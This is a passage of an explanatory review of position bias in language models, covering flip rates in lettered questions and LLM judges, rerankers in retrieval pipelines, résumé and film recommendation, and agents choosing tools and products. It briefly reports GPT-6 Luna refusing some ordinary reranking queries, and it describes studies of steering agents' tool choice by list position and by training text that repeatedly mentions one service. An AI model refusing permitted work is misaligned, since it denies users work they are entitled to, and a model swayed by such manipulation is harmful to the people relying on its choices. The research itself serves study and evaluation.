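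As the list grew, the models' choices became more concentrated on early options, which suggests that position contributed to the drop in accuracy. The drop alone is not evidence of position bias, because a longer list makes any choice harder. Prompt length seems to matter less. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to a short list never lowered accuracy by more than 8.5 points, though the prompts with 160 diagnoses were longer, at about 18,600 tokens.

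### Close options and uncertain models

To find out when order matters, Huang and colleagues needed a measure of the model's opinion that didn't depend on order. They showed Qwen3-8B one option at a time and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the answer to whether it was correct:

$$f(o) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid o) - \log P(\text{no} \mid o).$$

Dividing $e^{f(o)}$ by its sum over all the options turns these scores into probabilities. With 20 options, the top three together usually held at least 99.9% of the probability. When a shuffle changed an answer, at least one of the old and new answers was among the top three in more than 90% of cases. Order therefore mostly affects which of a few high-probability options the model chooses.

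Order also mattered much more when the model was unsure. The flip rate was 7% when the top option had a probability of at least 99.9%, about 17% when it had between 90% and 99.9%, and more than a third when it had less than 80%. The model's confidence in its ordinary answer to the full list hardly reflected this uncertainty, averaging between 93% and 99.5%. A program that holds back only when the reported confidence is low would miss many of the choices that depend on order.

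Growing uncertainty explains part of the effect of longer lists. As the number of options rose from 2 to 20, the share of questions on which the top option had less than 90% probability grew from 7% to 24%, while the share on which it had at least 99.9% fell from 82% to 43%. The measured flip rate rose from about 5% to 18%. Combining the flip rates measured at each level of certainty with 20 options and the two-option mix of certainty levels gives a flip rate of about 10%. By this rough estimate, growing uncertainty accounts for somewhat more than half of the increase, so longer lists must also make order matter more at a given level of uncertainty.

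*Overwhelmed by Choice* found a similar change inside the models. It scored each option by its average log-probability per token and compared the correct option with the highest-scoring wrong one. As the number of options rose from 5 to 160, the correct option's lead shrank from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B and from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B, where the wrong option then scored higher. The lead shrank mostly because the correct option's score fell. When the lead is smaller, even a constant preference for early options will determine more answers.

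The results for judges also fit this pattern. Norman and colleagues found that the median flip rate of 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test of mathematics, coding and other tasks. Between the two tests, the flip rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B but fell by about 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The latter two agreed with the reference verdicts more than 95% of the time on JudgeBench and about 85% on MT-Bench, so the answers were clearer to them on the test meant to be harder.

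Zarei and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty less directly. They kept the summaries to similar lengths, so that the judges had few differences to go on, and found flip rates of up to 53% when the judges had to name a winner. But the pairs that caused flips were barely more similar in wording than the others, with an average similarity of 0.876 against 0.868. This is weak evidence against a role for uncertainty, because all the pairs were quite similar, and two summaries can use similar words and still differ in quality.

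Order can determine a model's choice even when the model prefers one of the options. Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on pairs of paint colours for a child's room. At temperature zero, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time. At temperature 1, with each question repeated, the models chose one colour significantly more often in eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level, which suggests that they were not indifferent between the colours in those cases.

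Suppose, in their numerical example, that the added randomness changes the value of the first option by anything from −0.4 to +0.4. The option worth 5.1 then wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, for an average of 62.5%. At temperature zero, the order overrides the model's preference for this option, so it wins exactly half the time, which hides the preference.

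### Option quality and the surrounding text

Which position a model favours can depend on how good the options are. Yin and colleagues grouped colours and job applicants' CVs into four quality levels and had three models choose between two options from the same level. All three favoured the first option at the highest level and the second at the lowest, but they switched at different points. When choosing between CVs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first only at the top level, while Llama 3 8B preferred it at the top two.

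With three options, models sometimes favoured the middle one. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always chose it among colours at the second-lowest level, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 83% of the time at the lowest. Llama 3 8B never chose the middle option at the second-highest level, and split its choices equally between the first and last. The researchers suggest that a model compares each option with an implicit standard, which gives a good first option an advantage and a poor one a disadvantage, but they acknowledge that this doesn't explain the preference for the middle.

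The experiment tested each model on only one pair of colours per quality level, so something particular to those colours could have produced the shift, although the similar pattern for CVs from four professions makes this less likely. The researchers also chose options between which the models had no consistent preference, so the effects are probably larger than in an ordinary list. If the shift is general, the opposite preferences could cancel out in a test that mixes good and poor options.

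The bias can also depend on where other text appears in the prompt. Zarei and colleagues placed a news article either before or after two summaries, which were always labelled A and B in that order. When the summaries came before the article, all four judges favoured B more often than A. When the article came first, three of the four favoured A more often. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed most, from favouring B 3.6 times as often as A to favouring A 52 times as often as B.

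In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A fixed preference for the first or last slot cannot explain why the preference reversed between layouts, and neither can a fixed preference for the letter A or B, because the letters stayed with the same slots. A slot preference measured with one prompt layout may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model, labels and options.

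## Ranking and reading retrieved passages

A language model that answers questions from a document collection usually reads only a few passages that a search system has selected and ranked. Many such systems work in stages. A fast first stage searches the whole collection, either by matching words, as the standard method BM25 does, or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It returns tens or hundreds of candidate passages. A reranker then compares these with the query more carefully and moves the best ones to the top. The language model reads the top passages and writes the answer. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

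Position bias can affect both the ranking and the reading of retrieved passages, because the reranker may itself be a language model. The passages normally reach both stages with the likeliest matches first.

### Scoring passages separately or together

A reranker can score each passage separately for relevance to the query, then sort the passages by score. Each input contains only the query and one passage, so the order of the candidates cannot affect the scores.

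Alternatively, the reranker can receive the whole list at once, with an identifier on each passage. It writes out the identifiers from best to worst, or the software sorts the passages by the probability the model gives each identifier. This takes fewer requests and lets the model compare passages, but the passages again have labels and positions that can bias the ranking.

Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, tried both methods with decision models. For the first, he asked whether a passage was relevant and used the probability of "yes" as its score. For the second, he sent all the candidates in one multiple-choice request. Shortened and slightly reworded, it looks like this:

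```json
{
  "state": {
    "query": "...",
    "passages": {"p0": "first passage", "p1": "second passage"}
  },
  "questions": {
    "best": {
      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "Pick the passage that best matches the query.",
      "criteria": {"p0": null, "p1": null}
    }
  }
}
```

The JSON request labels each passage with a key, and the model answers with one of these keys. The keys follow the order of the list, like the letters on a multiple-choice exam, so shuffling the passages measures the combined effect of position and label.

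The software that passes a request to the model can also change the order of the options. Google's service sorts the option labels alphabetically before passing them to its model, which would put p10 ahead of p2. Gruber avoided this by numbering the labels p00 to p99 for that model.

### Shuffling the candidates

Gruber measures ranking quality with nDCG@10, the normalised discounted cumulative gain of the ten highest-ranked passages. Each passage has a relevance grade $g_i$, and a passage counts for less the further down it is:

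$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Dividing this by the value for the best possible ranking gives a score between 0 and 1. If a query has just one relevant passage, the score is 1 when that passage comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.5 when it comes third and 0 when it ranks below tenth.

SciFact, one of the test sets, asks for research abstracts that support or contradict a scientific claim. BM25 supplied up to 100 candidates per claim, and its own ranking scored 0.679. Gruber ran the multiple-choice request once in BM25's order and once in a random order. The last column gives the scores of the same models when they judged one passage at a time:

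| Model | BM25's order | Shuffled | Change | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.787 | 0.657 | −0.130 | 0.800 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 0.802 | 0.753 | −0.049 | 0.799 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 0.525 | 0.180 | −0.345 | 0.793 |
| Gemini Decision 1 | 0.800 | 0.803 | +0.003 | 0.772 |

After the shuffle, Perplexity v1.2 ranked the abstracts slightly worse than BM25 did by matching words. Drex Max lost two thirds of its score, the two smaller Perplexity models lost 0.032 and 0.036, and GPT-6 Luna lost nothing. Gemini's result barely changed, so a list of 100 passages doesn't by itself make a model depend on the order.

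Drex Max had trouble with the long request even before the shuffle. The highest probability it gave any passage had a median of 0.107, compared with 0.861 for Perplexity v1.2. On the English test sets with short passages, it improved on BM25 by 0.112 when the requests were smallest but did worse than BM25 when they were largest. The model could judge the same abstracts well one at a time, but it probably couldn't tell most of the 100 apart when it saw them together, so their order could affect its choice more.

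The changes were much smaller on two other test sets, both from BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries take reasoning to match with a document. BM25 scored only 0.181 and 0.247 on them. Perplexity v1.2's nDCG did not fall on one and fell by 0.014 on the other, but the model may still have relied on the order. A fall in nDCG depends on both how much the model relies on the order and how informative that order is. If BM25's ranking is close to random, replacing it with another random order will lower nDCG little on average, even if it changes the answer to every query. A flip rate would reveal such changes.

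One BRIGHT result went the other way. On LeetCode programming problems, the small Perplexity Flash v1.2 scored 0.196 with BM25's order and 0.233 after the shuffle. Trust in BM25 doesn't explain this well, since BM25's own order scored 0.247, higher than both. The model may have favoured slots other than the first ones, but the gain could also be mostly chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.068.

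GPT-6 Luna refused some queries, which counted as 0, and its refusals depended on the order of the passages. On LeetCode it refused 16 queries in BM25's order and 9 after the shuffle, so part of its 0.029 gain on that set comes from answering more often.

### Tied scores

A reranking system's output can depend on the order of the input passages even when its model's scores do not. If the model gives ten passages the same score, the software usually keeps them in the order in which they arrived. With BM25's order, the relevant passage is likely to be near the top of the tied group. After a shuffle it could be anywhere in the group, so the measured quality falls although the model's scores haven't changed. A simple comparison of the two runs would count this drop as position bias and overstate the effect.

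Gruber therefore put tied passages in a random order in both runs. For most models this made almost no difference, lowering the result with BM25's order by at most 0.002. GPT-6 Luna was the exception because it rounds its probabilities. On SciFact it gave only four or five different scores to a query's 100 candidates, and for 32% of the queries its top ten was the same as BM25's. On BRIGHT's biology queries, breaking its ties at random lowered its result from 0.315 to an average of 0.293 over all possible tie orders.

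Ties also affect rerankers that score passages separately. Jev 1.14 rounds its passage scores to two decimals, which creates ties. On Touché-2020, a set of debate questions where BM25 beats every reranker, breaking ties randomly lowered Jev's benchmark score from 0.346 to 0.279. The whole difference came from the sorting step, because Jev's input did not include the order of the passages.

Rerankers that write out a list of identifiers have a similar problem, because they sometimes omit passages. According to *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the usual remedy is to append the missing passages in first-stage order. Their order in the new ranking then again comes from the first stage rather than from the reranker.

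### First-stage order as evidence

If the search system puts good matches first, a passage's place in the list says something about its relevance. Suppose that the first result is relevant 30% of the time and the twentieth 3% of the time. If a passage's text $t$ and its first-stage rank $r$ are independent sources of evidence, Bayes' rule combines them as

$$\frac{P(\text{relevant}\mid t,r)}{P(\text{irrelevant}\mid t,r)}=\frac{P(t\mid \text{relevant})}{P(t\mid \text{irrelevant})}\times\frac{P(\text{relevant}\mid r)}{P(\text{irrelevant}\mid r)}.$$

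The last factor is 0.43 for the first result and 0.031 for the twentieth. The twentieth passage is therefore the better choice only if the text favours it over the first by a factor of more than about 14. On this view, a model that prefers early passages uses the available information well, and a reranker that ignores the order discards some of it.

The first-stage rank and the reranker's own assessment are rarely independent, however. BM25 computes its ranking from the same words that the reranker processes, so the rank may add little if the reranker assesses the passage well. The rank should help most when the first stage uses information that the reranker doesn't have.

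Gruber's tests on long German documents come close to that situation. The documents have a median length of about 8,400 tokens, and the answer can be anywhere in them. In one version, the rerankers received only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, while the first-stage search had covered much more of the text. On the three sets with a good first stage, the search ranking alone averaged 0.590. Perplexity v1.3 scored 0.525 when it received 20 documents in that order, 0.505 when Gruber shuffled them, and 0.444 when it judged them one at a time. The order helped, as the evidence view predicts, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement over judging documents one at a time. When the model could read 8,192 tokens of each document, shuffling made no significant difference on any German set.

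A fixed bonus for early slots would produce the same pattern, because such a bonus also matters most when the text leaves the model uncertain. The SciFact results count somewhat against the explanation that the model uses the order as helpful information. Perplexity v1.2 scored 0.800 when given no order and 0.787 when given BM25's order, so the order did not visibly improve the score. A list of 100 passages may be hard for the model, and the order may make up for some of the difficulty.

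Sensible use of a ranking should also depend on how good the ranking is. To see how much of Perplexity v1.3's overall result came from the order, Gruber shuffled the candidates on all 35 test sets:

| Test sets | Passages per list | First stage alone | Search order | Shuffled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL, web passages | up to 100 | 0.493 | 0.712 | 0.686 | −0.026 |
| BEIR, mixed English topics | up to 100 | 0.438 | 0.529 | 0.495 | −0.034 |
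| Full news articles | up to 100 | 0.401 | 0.568 | 0.539 | −0.029 |
| BRIGHT | up to 100 | 0.137 | 0.263 | 0.257 | −0.006 |
| Long German documents | 20 | 0.507 | 0.530 | 0.522 | −0.009 |
| Chunks of 2,000 tokens | 20 | 0.579 | 0.629 | 0.622 | −0.007 |

The first-stage rankings were strongest for the German documents and the chunks, yet shuffling them lowered scores only slightly. The length of the list seems to matter more. In a pilot with only 20 SciFact candidates, shuffling changed the score of each of three models by at most 0.016. Within BEIR, shuffling lowered the model's score by 0.049 on SciFact and by 0.042 on the medical set NFCorpus, even though BM25 scored only 0.337 on NFCorpus. The model doesn't appear to rely less on the order when the ranking is worse, although the request contains no information about where the order came from or how good it is.

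The dependence on order therefore does little harm when the candidates come from an ordinary search engine, and Gruber recommends sending them in first-stage order. It becomes a bias when the order is arbitrary, for instance when a program pools results from several sources that have no common score, or when news articles arrive by date. In such cases Gruber recommends asking a separate question about each passage. Averaged over the six groups in the table, Perplexity v1.3 scored 0.538 with the list in search order, 0.520 with the list shuffled and 0.532 with separate questions, so the list format did slightly better than separate questions only when the list was in search order.

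### Rerankers trained on ordered lists

Some rerankers learn their preference for early passages from training. Qiao and colleagues studied 7-billion-parameter models trained on GPT-4's rankings of passages for queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches. In the training inputs, passages near the top were much more likely to be relevant. A model can lower its training error by favoring early passages, but this pattern may not hold in later inputs.

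They compared several rerankers with the candidates in search order and in random order. The scores are nDCG@10 times 100, averaged over ten datasets:

| Reranker | Search order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ListT5 | 49.1 | 48.8 |
| RankZephyr | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| First | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| DebiasFirst | 52.4 | 52.0 |
| DebiasFirst, trained without reordered lists | 50.2 | 40.3 |

The last row is the clearest evidence for the role of training. The model trained without reordered lists lost almost ten points when the passages were shuffled, and fell below the 43.1 points of the search system that supplied them. The full DebiasFirst, whose training puts every passage in many positions and weights the positions to even out their influence, lost 0.4 points.

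First was probably trained on randomly shuffled lists, although the paper describes it as having no protection against position bias. On every dataset, its scores on shuffled lists match those of a variant trained that way. The ten-point loss is a better estimate of what happens without such training.

Qiao and colleagues also ran a version of the answer-moving test, placing the relevant passage in each of the 20 slots in turn. The older rerankers did worse when the passage came late, while DebiasFirst did about equally well in every slot. But RankZephyr did better than DebiasFirst in the first three slots, and First and ListT5 did better in the first four. A preference for early passages helps when the search system has already put the right one near the top. DebiasFirst still had the highest average score when passages were given in search order, although it scored lower than First on two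 of the ten datasets. This suggests that a reranker can give up most of its preference for early passages without performing worse in ordinary use.

Training on ordered lists doesn't always produce position bias. *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (2024) kept the search order in its training data but had the model process each candidate separately before comparing them. Reversing or shuffling the candidates then caused no significant drop in performance. A model can hardly learn to favour early passages if its representation of each passage doesn't depend on the passages before it.

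### Recommending films, books and job candidates

Recommendation resembles reranking, except that the "query" is a person's history or a job description. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, gave LLaMA 3.3 70B the titles of films a user had liked, followed by a list of other films to rank. Every title had the same bullet and the model answered with titles, so the list was unlabelled.

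They shuffled each list, had the model rank it, and then repeated the request with the list reversed. To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's tau. If two rankings of $n$ items agree on the order of $n_c$ pairs and disagree on $n_d$, then

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and unrelated ones average 0. The share of pairs in a different order is $(1-\tau)/2$. The results were:

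| Items in the list | Films, tau | Pairs that changed | Books, tau | Pairs that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 17% | 0.55 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.55 | 23% | 0.48 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.47 | 27% | 0.47 | 27% |

Some of this is ordinary variation between replies. The experiment provides a rough baseline for that variation, because the researchers kept one kind of film list in a fixed order, alternating popular and unpopular titles. Repeated rankings of those ten-item lists had an average tau of 0.90, meaning about 5% of pairs changed order. For shuffled lists of ten, the average was 0.71, or about 15% of pairs. Shuffling thus roughly tripled the disagreement, though the baseline used a different selection of films.

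The correlation between the input order and the output ranking was only 0.16 to 0.27 across the two datasets, so the model did not simply copy the list it received. Tau weights all pairs equally, so a swap between the 28th and 29th films counts as much as a swap between the first two. Many of the changes may be among films the user would never see recommended. Still, the experiment shows a clear effect of order with no labels in the prompt.

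In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, Du and Liu (2026) studied a labelled version of the task and separated label bias from position bias. Each prompt contained a job posting and 15 résumés labelled A to O, only one of which matched the job. They moved the matching résumé through the 15 positions and measured the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank the model gave that résumé. The small model ChatGLM3-6B did well when the matching résumé came first and much worse when it was further down, with a slight recovery at the end. The large commercial model GLM-4-Plus was better overall but also did best when the matching résumé was near either end of the list.

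Fine-tuning ChatGLM3-6B on job data made it far more accurate, but it still did best with the right résumé in the first slot. When Du and Liu shuffled the letters labeling the résumés without moving the right one, the first slot's advantage disappeared, so it had come mostly from the letter A. The slot still mattered with the letters shuffled, as the model's score differed by 0.21 between the best and worst slots. The difference was 0.014 for their own design, L3TR, which places every résumé at the same internal distance from the job posting.

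The two biases also interacted. The fine-tuned model did best with A in the first slot, D in the fourth and G in the seventh, which are their alphabetical positions. It had learned to associate certain letters with certain slots. A simple preference for A or for the first slot would not produce this pattern. The result may not carry over to other models, because this one was trained on lists of only four résumés without random letters and probably had little practice answering with later letters.

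Du and Liu also used the first-slot advantage by having a separate, simpler model sort the résumés so that likely matches came first. This raised the score from 0.228 to 0.386 for the untuned ChatGLM3-6B and from 0.768 to 0.805 for the fine-tuned model. GLM-4-Plus gained 0.009 and L3TR almost nothing. The most biased models gained most, as would be expected if they were repeating the simpler model's ranking rather than assessing the résumés any better.

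### Answering from retrieved passages

In the last stage, the model answers the user's question in its own words. It doesn't have to name a passage, so label bias can't directly affect the answer. Position can still matter if the model is more likely to overlook a passage in some positions than in others.

This problem became known as "lost in the middle" after a 2023 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They found that models used a document better when it was at the beginning or end of a long prompt than when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the document with the answer was in the middle, as *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* recounts.

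That paper, published in October 2026, repeated the experiment with current models. Each prompt contained 20 documents followed by a question. One document held the answer, and the researchers placed it first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and required the reply to match the reference answer exactly. The table gives the largest gap in accuracy between the five places, in percentage points, with the models' thinking mode off:

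| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The gaps are far smaller than in 2023. In English they range from 2.1 to 6.8 points, and only the smallest model exceeds 3.5. Chance could explain much of the smaller gaps, because two points is only about ten questions out of 500 and each gap is the difference between the best and worst of five results. Most models still did somewhat better when the answer was at the beginning or end, but in the paper's multiple-choice tests the first position was usually the best.

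GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese was 2.7 points here, compared with 20.8 on Chinese multiple-choice questions. The datasets differ, but if the model can find an answer anywhere among 20 Chinese documents, poor reading of Chinese is unlikely to have caused the larger gap. The lettered format, or the way the multiple-choice study scored the letters, is a more likely cause.

The experiment probably makes the task easier than real search does. The 19 other documents were picked at random from the same dataset, and most were probably unrelated to the question. A search engine returns passages that resemble the right one, including outdated or contradictory ones. Since order matters most when a model has trouble telling the candidates apart, the gaps could be larger with real search results. The new study also used different questions from the 2023 one, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

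Thinking mode made the two DeepSeek models perform more evenly across document positions. To find out why, the researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 38% of them, the model without thinking had failed to resolve a conflict between documents, and in 28% it had missed the most relevant document. They found no clear reason for the rest. These cases explain why thinking improved the answers in general but don't show how much of the improvement came from documents in the middle.

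### Results beyond the first page

A model may never see passages that come late in a tool's response, because tools often cut long responses into chunks and send only the first, leaving the agent to request more. In *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026), Petrova, Mazniak and State examined whether agents request the remaining chunks, using the logs of a program that passes tool responses to coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. The agents never asked for a second chunk and went straight on to their next step of reasoning or editing. The paper also reports a replication on logs from two outside teams.

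The order of results therefore has an effect separate from any bias in the model's reading, because the model does not see an item ranked just below the cut. The search was also a limit in this setting. The agents' text search found the file they needed in at most 55.8% of tasks, so no reordering could have put it in the first chunk more often.

Order within the first chunk seems to have mattered much less. *Agents Don't Paginate: First-Chunk Inclusion Is What Drives Tool-Response Accuracy* (2026), a blog post, reports a controlled experiment in which moving the relevant content higher up did not improve accuracy. This fits the small gaps that current models show with 20 documents. For a coding agent that reads everything it receives, the cut-off may be the most important position in the list.

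## Choosing from unlabelled lists of search results, tools and products

Language models still show position bias when they choose from a list without answer letters. In experiments with tools and products identified only by name or title, models favoured certain positions. The order could determine most of the choices when the items were interchangeable, but it sometimes had no effect when only one item could do the job.

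The experiments described here show that position affects which items models choose from unlabelled lists. They do not establish whether removing the letters makes this bias smaller or larger, because none of them directly compares lettered and unlabelled lists. A direct test would show a model the same items as a lettered list and as a JSON array, shuffle both, and compare the position effects.

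A preference for the letter A cannot affect a choice that the model makes by naming a hotel or calling a tool. But the items still appear in sequence, so whatever makes a model favour early or late options in a lettered question can also affect this choice.

Models can also be biased towards certain names. A model writes its answer token by token, and some names are more probable than others regardless of the items' merits. A provider that appears on thousands of web pages may have an advantage over one that was absent from the training data. Unlike a letter label, a name stays with its item when the list is shuffled, so a model that favours the title "Solar power" will tend to choose it in any position. If shuffling an unlabelled list changes more answers than repeating the identical request does, a preference for certain names cannot be the whole cause.

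This reasoning fails if the identifiers depend on the items' positions in the list, like the ids "vs_0" and "vs_1" in OpenAI's sample server. Several experiments on lists without letters have a version of this problem, so the exact format of the prompt and answer matters.

### Two tools that do the same thing

An agent's tools are one of the most common unlabelled lists. Each tool has a name, a description and an input specification, and the model chooses one by writing a call that contains its name. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took requests from a benchmark of function calls and offered models two copies of the tool each request needed. GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. It used at least one correctly in 81.0%, so it used both correctly in 12.8% and only the second in 0.8%. Qwen2.5-7B never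 used the second copy correctly.

Calling the first of two identical tools is not a mistake, but a preference for the first tool matters in a tool marketplace, where competing services can be nearly as alike and each call may earn the provider money. The names of the two copies ended in "1" and "2", so the experiment cannot distinguish a preference for the first slot from a preference for the number 1.

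Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, avoided this by using uninformative tool names and balancing which tool received which name. The model had to call exactly one of two tools, and every trial ran in both orders. With identical descriptions, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models, each chose a tool about 72 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second, which means they picked the first slot about 86% of the time. On kinds of tool that Wang had set aside until the analysis was fixed, the gap was 65 points for nano (three kinds) and 35 points for mini (two kinds), so its size seems to depend on the task.

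An earlier, exploratory set of trials covered more models, again with two neutral descriptions. GPT-4o always picked the first tool, GPT-5.4-mini did so 97% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 about 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first tool only 21% of the time. Being listed first may therefore help a tool's provider with one model but hurt it with another.

### Five services from a marketplace

*BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used real services with their own names and differently worded descriptions, collected from a large marketplace in ten groups of five. The services in each group did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text, and could all handle the same 100 requests. The researchers ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every service appeared in every position once. Each time, the model wrote some brief reasoning and then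 called one service.

To measure bias, they compared the model's choices with an even split, using the total variation distance. With five options, this is 0 if the choices are spread evenly and 0.8 if they all fall on one option. The researchers calculated it once across services and once across slots:

| Model | Distance across services | Distance across slots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
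| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

With 500 choices per group, chance would produce a distance of only about 0.04, so every model had a clear position bias. About half of DeepSeek's choices would have had to move to other slots to make the split even. Blankenstein and colleagues report that the models mostly favoured the early slots, which cannot be determined from the distance alone.

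In most groups, a model strongly preferred either one service or certain slots. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Each service occupies each of the five slots once, so a model that always calls the same service must choose every slot equally often. A strong preference for a service therefore leaves little room for position bias. A model with no favourite service could also have spread its calls evenly over the slots, but these models mostly chose by position. This supports the researchers' conclusion that models rely more on order when no service stands out.

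Names seem to explain only a small part of the preferences for particular services. Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, swapped them between services, and did the same with the descriptions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling the descriptions and input specifications moved the distribution of choices by an average distance of 0.45, and scrambling only the most popular service's description moved it by 0.42. Changing the names had smaller and less consistent effects. This makes sense in a tool list, where the description contains most of the information about what a tool does. Names could matter more in a list of brand names without descriptions.

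The researchers also tested whether familiarity can create a preference by further training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-detection service. The service's share of the model's calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. This was still below an even share of 20%, so familiarity was far from enough to make the service a favourite. The training text repeated the service's description as well as its name, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

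Longer lists did not reliably increase the bias here. When Qwen3 235B chose from between two and five sentiment-analysis services, the bias depended more on which services were listed than on how many. Five is a short list, though, and the clearest effects of length in lettered questions appear with many more options.

### Eight products in a JSON array

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to an ordinary list of search results. The researchers gave models eight products as a JSON array and asked them to pick one for a typical buyer. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. The researchers shuffled the order and randomly changed the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags, so no position was systematically better on any of these features.

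They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model. It gives each product $j$ a utility $U_j$, which is the sum of effects for its slot, price, rating and other features, and assumes that

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{U_k}}.$$

If the eight products are identical except for their slots, the estimated effects imply these chances of selection, compared with 12.5% for an unbiased model:

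| Slot | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| 2 | 16% | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 13% | 22% |
| 4 | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| 6 | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| 7 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 8 | 4% | 9% | 11% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the chance of an item being chosen falls almost steadily down the list. GPT-4.1 chooses the first slot most often and the others about equally often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses the third most often. The Gemini figures are less certain because they come from 800 lists instead of 4,000. Only its third slot differs significantly from the last.

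The slot effects can also be expressed in money. Suppose a product moves from the last slot to the first and its price rises by a factor $\lambda$. Its utility stays the same if

$$\lambda = e^{-\beta_{\text{slot}}/\beta_{\text{price}}},$$

where $\beta_{\text{slot}}$ is the effect of the first slot compared with the last and $\beta_{\text{price}}$ is the effect of the logarithm of the price. For Claude Sonnet 4, these are 2.010 and −2.575, which gives a factor of about 2.2. A product at the top could cost more than twice as much as one at the bottom and be equally likely to sell. For GPT-4.1 the factor is about 1.6. An "Overall Pick" tag from the shop had an even larger effect than the first slot in all three models.

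The answer format makes this an imperfect test of an unlabelled list. The model had to reply with a JSON object that began with the product's number, from 1 to 8, followed by its title and the reason for the choice. A general preference for writing "1" could therefore explain part of the first slot's advantage, as a preference for "A" could in a lettered question.

Allouah and colleagues also ran the experiment with screenshots of a web shop that showed the same products in two rows of four. Each model first explained its reasoning and then used a tool to put one product in the shopping cart. All three models favoured the top row even though they did not have to give a number, so numbers probably did not cause the whole effect in the JSON version.

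However, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured different positions in the two versions. With identical products, it would choose the second product in the top row about 27% of the time and the first about 12%, but in the JSON array it clearly favoured the first product. GPT-4.1 favoured the first product in both. The number in the JSON answer may have contributed to Claude's preference for the first product there, or its position preference may depend on the layout. The order of reasoning and choice also differed between the versions, so the comparison cannot identify the cause.

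Telling the models not to let position influence them had little effect. In the JSON version, the first slot's share of GPT-4.1's choices fell from 27% to 24%, and the third slot's share of Gemini's choices fell from 22% to 18%. Allouah and colleagues conclude that the instruction weakens the bias without removing it. This is only partly true for Claude. Most slots became less likely to be chosen relative to the last one, but the first slot barely did, so its share of choices would rise from 30% to 35%.

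A model update can change the preference too. In the screenshot version, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, while the released model clearly favoured the top. The figures for these three models, all from 2025, are therefore not reliable estimates for their successors.

### Hotels, films and listings that an agent has to open

Position effects are much weaker in some unlabelled lists. In the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, the average drop from the first slot to the last was 3.7 percentage points, while the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 in the product table is 26 points. These figures are not comparable, because the table assumes identical products and the hotels differed in price, rating and other features. Differences in model, list length and answer format may also contribute to the gap.

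Shuffling also had a limited effect on the unlabelled film lists of Bito and colleagues, where most pairs of films kept their order. Both experiments suggest that position can have a modest influence when the items give the model plenty of information to judge them by.

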